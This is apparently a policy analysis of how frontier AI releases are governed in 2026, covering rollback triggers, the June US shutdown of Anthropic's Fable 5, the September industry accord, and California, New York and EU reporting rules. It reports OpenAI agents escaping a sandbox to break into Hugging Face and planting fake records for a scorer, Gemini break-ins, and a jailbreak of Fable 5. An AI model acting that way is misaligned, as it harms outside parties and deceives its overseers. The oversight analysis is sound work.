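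The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This exception is likely to become more important as open-weight models catch up.

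A developer could set more definite conditions in advance. These are inferred, not taken from any published framework:

- If an agent attacks a real outsider without authorization, the developer stops that kind of work for all users until it understands the cause.
- If a reusable jailbreak unlocks restricted abilities and the developer cannot fix it within days, only vetted users keep those abilities.
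- If a monitor loses information it needs, such as the model's reasoning, the developer suspends the tasks that depend on it.
- If a test turns out to have leaked its answers, or the model usually recognised it, the developer reconsiders any decision that relied on it.

For less serious failures, a developer should decide beforehand how many would be enough to narrow access again. Suppose it widened access assuming that a certain failure would occur at most once in 10,000 runs. If that were true, the chance of four or more in the first 10,000 runs would be about 2%, so a fourth failure would be a good reason to go back to the smaller group. Choosing the number beforehand makes it harder to explain away each failure as it occurs, as OpenAI's staff did with the early alerts before the Hugging Face break-in.

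Withdrawing a model is expensive once customers have built products on it, which gives a developer a reason to wait too long. Keeping the previous model available would lower that cost, because customers could switch back to it while the developer investigated.

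## Who should decide whether a model is released?

Developers still make most release decisions, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of a third. There is a good case for letting someone other than the developer stop a release, because much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people outside the company. But the government's process that month was poor, because it had no published standard and little technical evidence.

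### What each party knows, wants and can enforce

| | Knows | Wants | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training records, past incidents, the model's raw reasoning | Revenue, a lead over rivals, a good reputation | Can hold back or withdraw any model whose weights are still private |
| Government | Secret intelligence about attackers, test results from several developers | National security, economic growth, political advantage | Orders backed by law |
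| Independent auditor | Whatever the developer shows it | A name for accuracy, and more work from the same clients | Nothing, unless a law or contract ties release to its findings |

Developers know the most and can act fastest. OpenAI's thresholds and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company can refuse to release its own product. But a developer's interests differ from the public's. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn the developer an extra $100 million and add a 20% chance of an incident that costs other people $1 billion. The expected damage is $200 million, twice the gain. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost is $20 million, so it still expects to make $80 million by releasing early.

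Government officials have a different bias, toward delay. People may blame them for approving a model that does harm, but if they delay a model, few will notice the flaws that defenders could have used it to fix. Officials may also want to reward friends or punish critics.

An auditor has less at stake in a release than the company does, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. Government testers don't depend on fees, though they may still face pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US testing centre CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about their independence.

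### The US interventions of June 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out a more formal arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose them.

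Under the order's wording, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model. Some news coverage described it as 30 days before public release, which comes later. The definition depends only on cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, its less restricted version, to selected defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

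Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Also on June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 after 19 days offline. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing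 System*.

Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but the difference may have mattered little because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Anthropic's later promises were not entirely voluntary either. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published include earlier access for government testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

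The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name and a stark contradiction of the June 2 order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the disclaimer applies only to one section of the order and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Still, a developer reading the order on June 2 would not have expected a shutdown ten days later.

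### The September accord

On September 29, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of them voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

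The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to the following:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety; announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

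The controls respond to the break-ins of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their purpose as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have the internal standards to be audited against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no date by which to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with one.

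The accord may become stricter. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

### Which rules are binding?

| Measure | Binding on developers? | Can anyone use it to stop a release? |
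|---|---|---|
| June executive order | No | No |
| Export-control directive | Yes | Yes, the Commerce Department |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | No, formally a request | Only with OpenAI's agreement |
| September accord | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
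| EU code of practice | No, but following it helps show compliance with the Act | No |
| Paris Call | No | No |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. They must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would hardly change the decision in the $100 million example above.

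New York's law largely follows California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice turns these duties into detailed steps. A developer that signs it gives EU officials a safety report on each new model and normally has independent evaluators test the model. It can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

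The EU rules cover risks throughout a model's development, but they apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that the company keeps internal. California's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, does not depend on release.

Companies keep considerable discretion under both systems. OpenAI wrote a framework to comply with them, in which it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Every six months, it reviews whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

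The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, leaves even more to the signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. A developer that considers outside testing inappropriate can therefore skip it without breaking its promise. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

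### Did the Hugging Face break-in have to be reported?

In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Bailey (2026) claims that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, but he cites no provision of any of them. He is right about New York because its law was not yet in force in July 2026.

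California's law is less clear. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
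- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

The break-in injured nobody, and the known damage was far less than $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a flaw in a sandbox is not deception, but some agents also put fake entries in the record of their work, which they expected a scorer to read. The company could also argue that the test was meant to elicit hacking, but ExploitGym tested whether agents could attack specified programs, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

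Whether this showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment. The fake entries were small and obvious tests, which favours OpenAI, but hundreds of agents were working together to attack another company at the time. California therefore had at least an arguable case for requiring a report. Bailey's claim is too definite, though he was writing six days after OpenAI's first disclosure, when little of this was public.

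The EU code is a closer fit because it expressly covers cyberattacks. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the agents, so the company's duty to report might depend on how much GPT-5.6 Sol contributed.

OpenAI also first judges whether an incident is reportable. If it reads the California provision narrowly, the state may never learn of an incident that was arguably reportable.

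A duty to report earlier containment failures could have done more than a duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have added little because OpenAI went public a day after linking its agents to the attack. Under a 15-day deadline, a report on the agents' first internet access in May would have been due by about June 10, a month before the attack. Regulators could get too many reports if every sandbox fault counted, so the duty could apply only when an agent reaches a system outside the company without permission.

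### The case for outside review

The main reason for outside review is that a developer can gain from a decision that harms others. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did the people whose private data the agents copied.

A developer may also misjudge what outsiders need to know. Google kept quiet for months about Gemini's break-ins at three organisations because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. That judgement may have been correct, but Google had an interest in reaching it.

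Outside reviewers can add useful evidence without knowing as much as the developer. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, outside evaluators had limited time but still found attacks on unauthorized targets that OpenAI's own decoy test had missed. People usually object that outsiders know too little to make good decisions. Developers have the records and the engineers, while a reviewer may get a model for only a few days, which is a reason to give reviewers more time and access.

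### The case against the June process

The evidence behind the export controls was weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an outside review supported it. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

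The government could defend a pause of a few days as a precaution, but 19 days is much harder to justify. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and a narrow jailbreak might have been the first sign of a broader one. OpenAI also acted on suspicion alone when it later restricted Astra. However, officials could have checked their suspicion by giving the same task to models already on sale.

A published standard would have helped. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Applied to the Amazon report, it might give these results:

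| Criterion | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability gained beyond existing tools | Low | Weaker models could do the same |
| Range of attacks it helps with | Low | It unlocked one kind of task |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Low to moderate | The method was simple, but the flaws were minor |
| Ease of finding the method | Uncertain | Researchers found it within days, but it was not widely known |

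Low scores would have pointed to a repair, which is how the episode ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. But developers shouldn't set the standard alone, because they would benefit from low scores.

The order was also poorly suited to the problem, because it covered only foreign nationals and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. The government seems to have used export controls because they were already available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department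 often does this for chip sales to China, but it had never used the power so broadly.

Secrecy made these problems harder to correct. The government did not publish the order against Anthropic or the framework it completed in August for reviewing new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, a coalition asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train models to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for stopping a release.

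The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Selected US organisations lost access for two weeks, and others for longer. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 about five months after Mythos 5 was released, so two weeks was nearly a tenth of the defenders' head start. They could still use Anthropic's other models, so the real loss was smaller.

The evidence of favouritism is mixed. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. But OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, also had to limit a release two weeks later. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Anthropic's models. Its stronger objection is that, without public rules, nobody can tell whether this one acted legitimately. Officials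 could give early access to one political party's organisation and not the other's, or hold back a model that competes with a friend's investment.

### Who should be able to say no?

The James Madison Institute warns that any control over releases will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, and prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. The danger is real, but the government intervened in June even without a law on model releases. It used a power meant for something else, which left Anthropic with fewer protections than a law written for releases could provide.

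Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to create a power to block or restrict dangerous models, with safeguards against abuse. Anthropic wants a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". The Center wants restrictions to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to override decisions. New legislation is probably necessary in any case. Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory approval system without a basis in statute.

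Such a law could give each party the work it does best. The developer would decide when a model was ready and supply the evidence. An auditor chosen by someone other than the developer would test the model and publish its main findings. The government could then stop the release for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, and would have to give its reasons to a court to extend that period. Officials could still respond quickly to a real emergency, but a mistaken stop like the one in June would expire unless they could defend it.

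Control over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. So auditors also need access to training and internal testing. The September accord could provide that access if the companies apply their new controls to unreleased models and let the auditors they hire in December check them.
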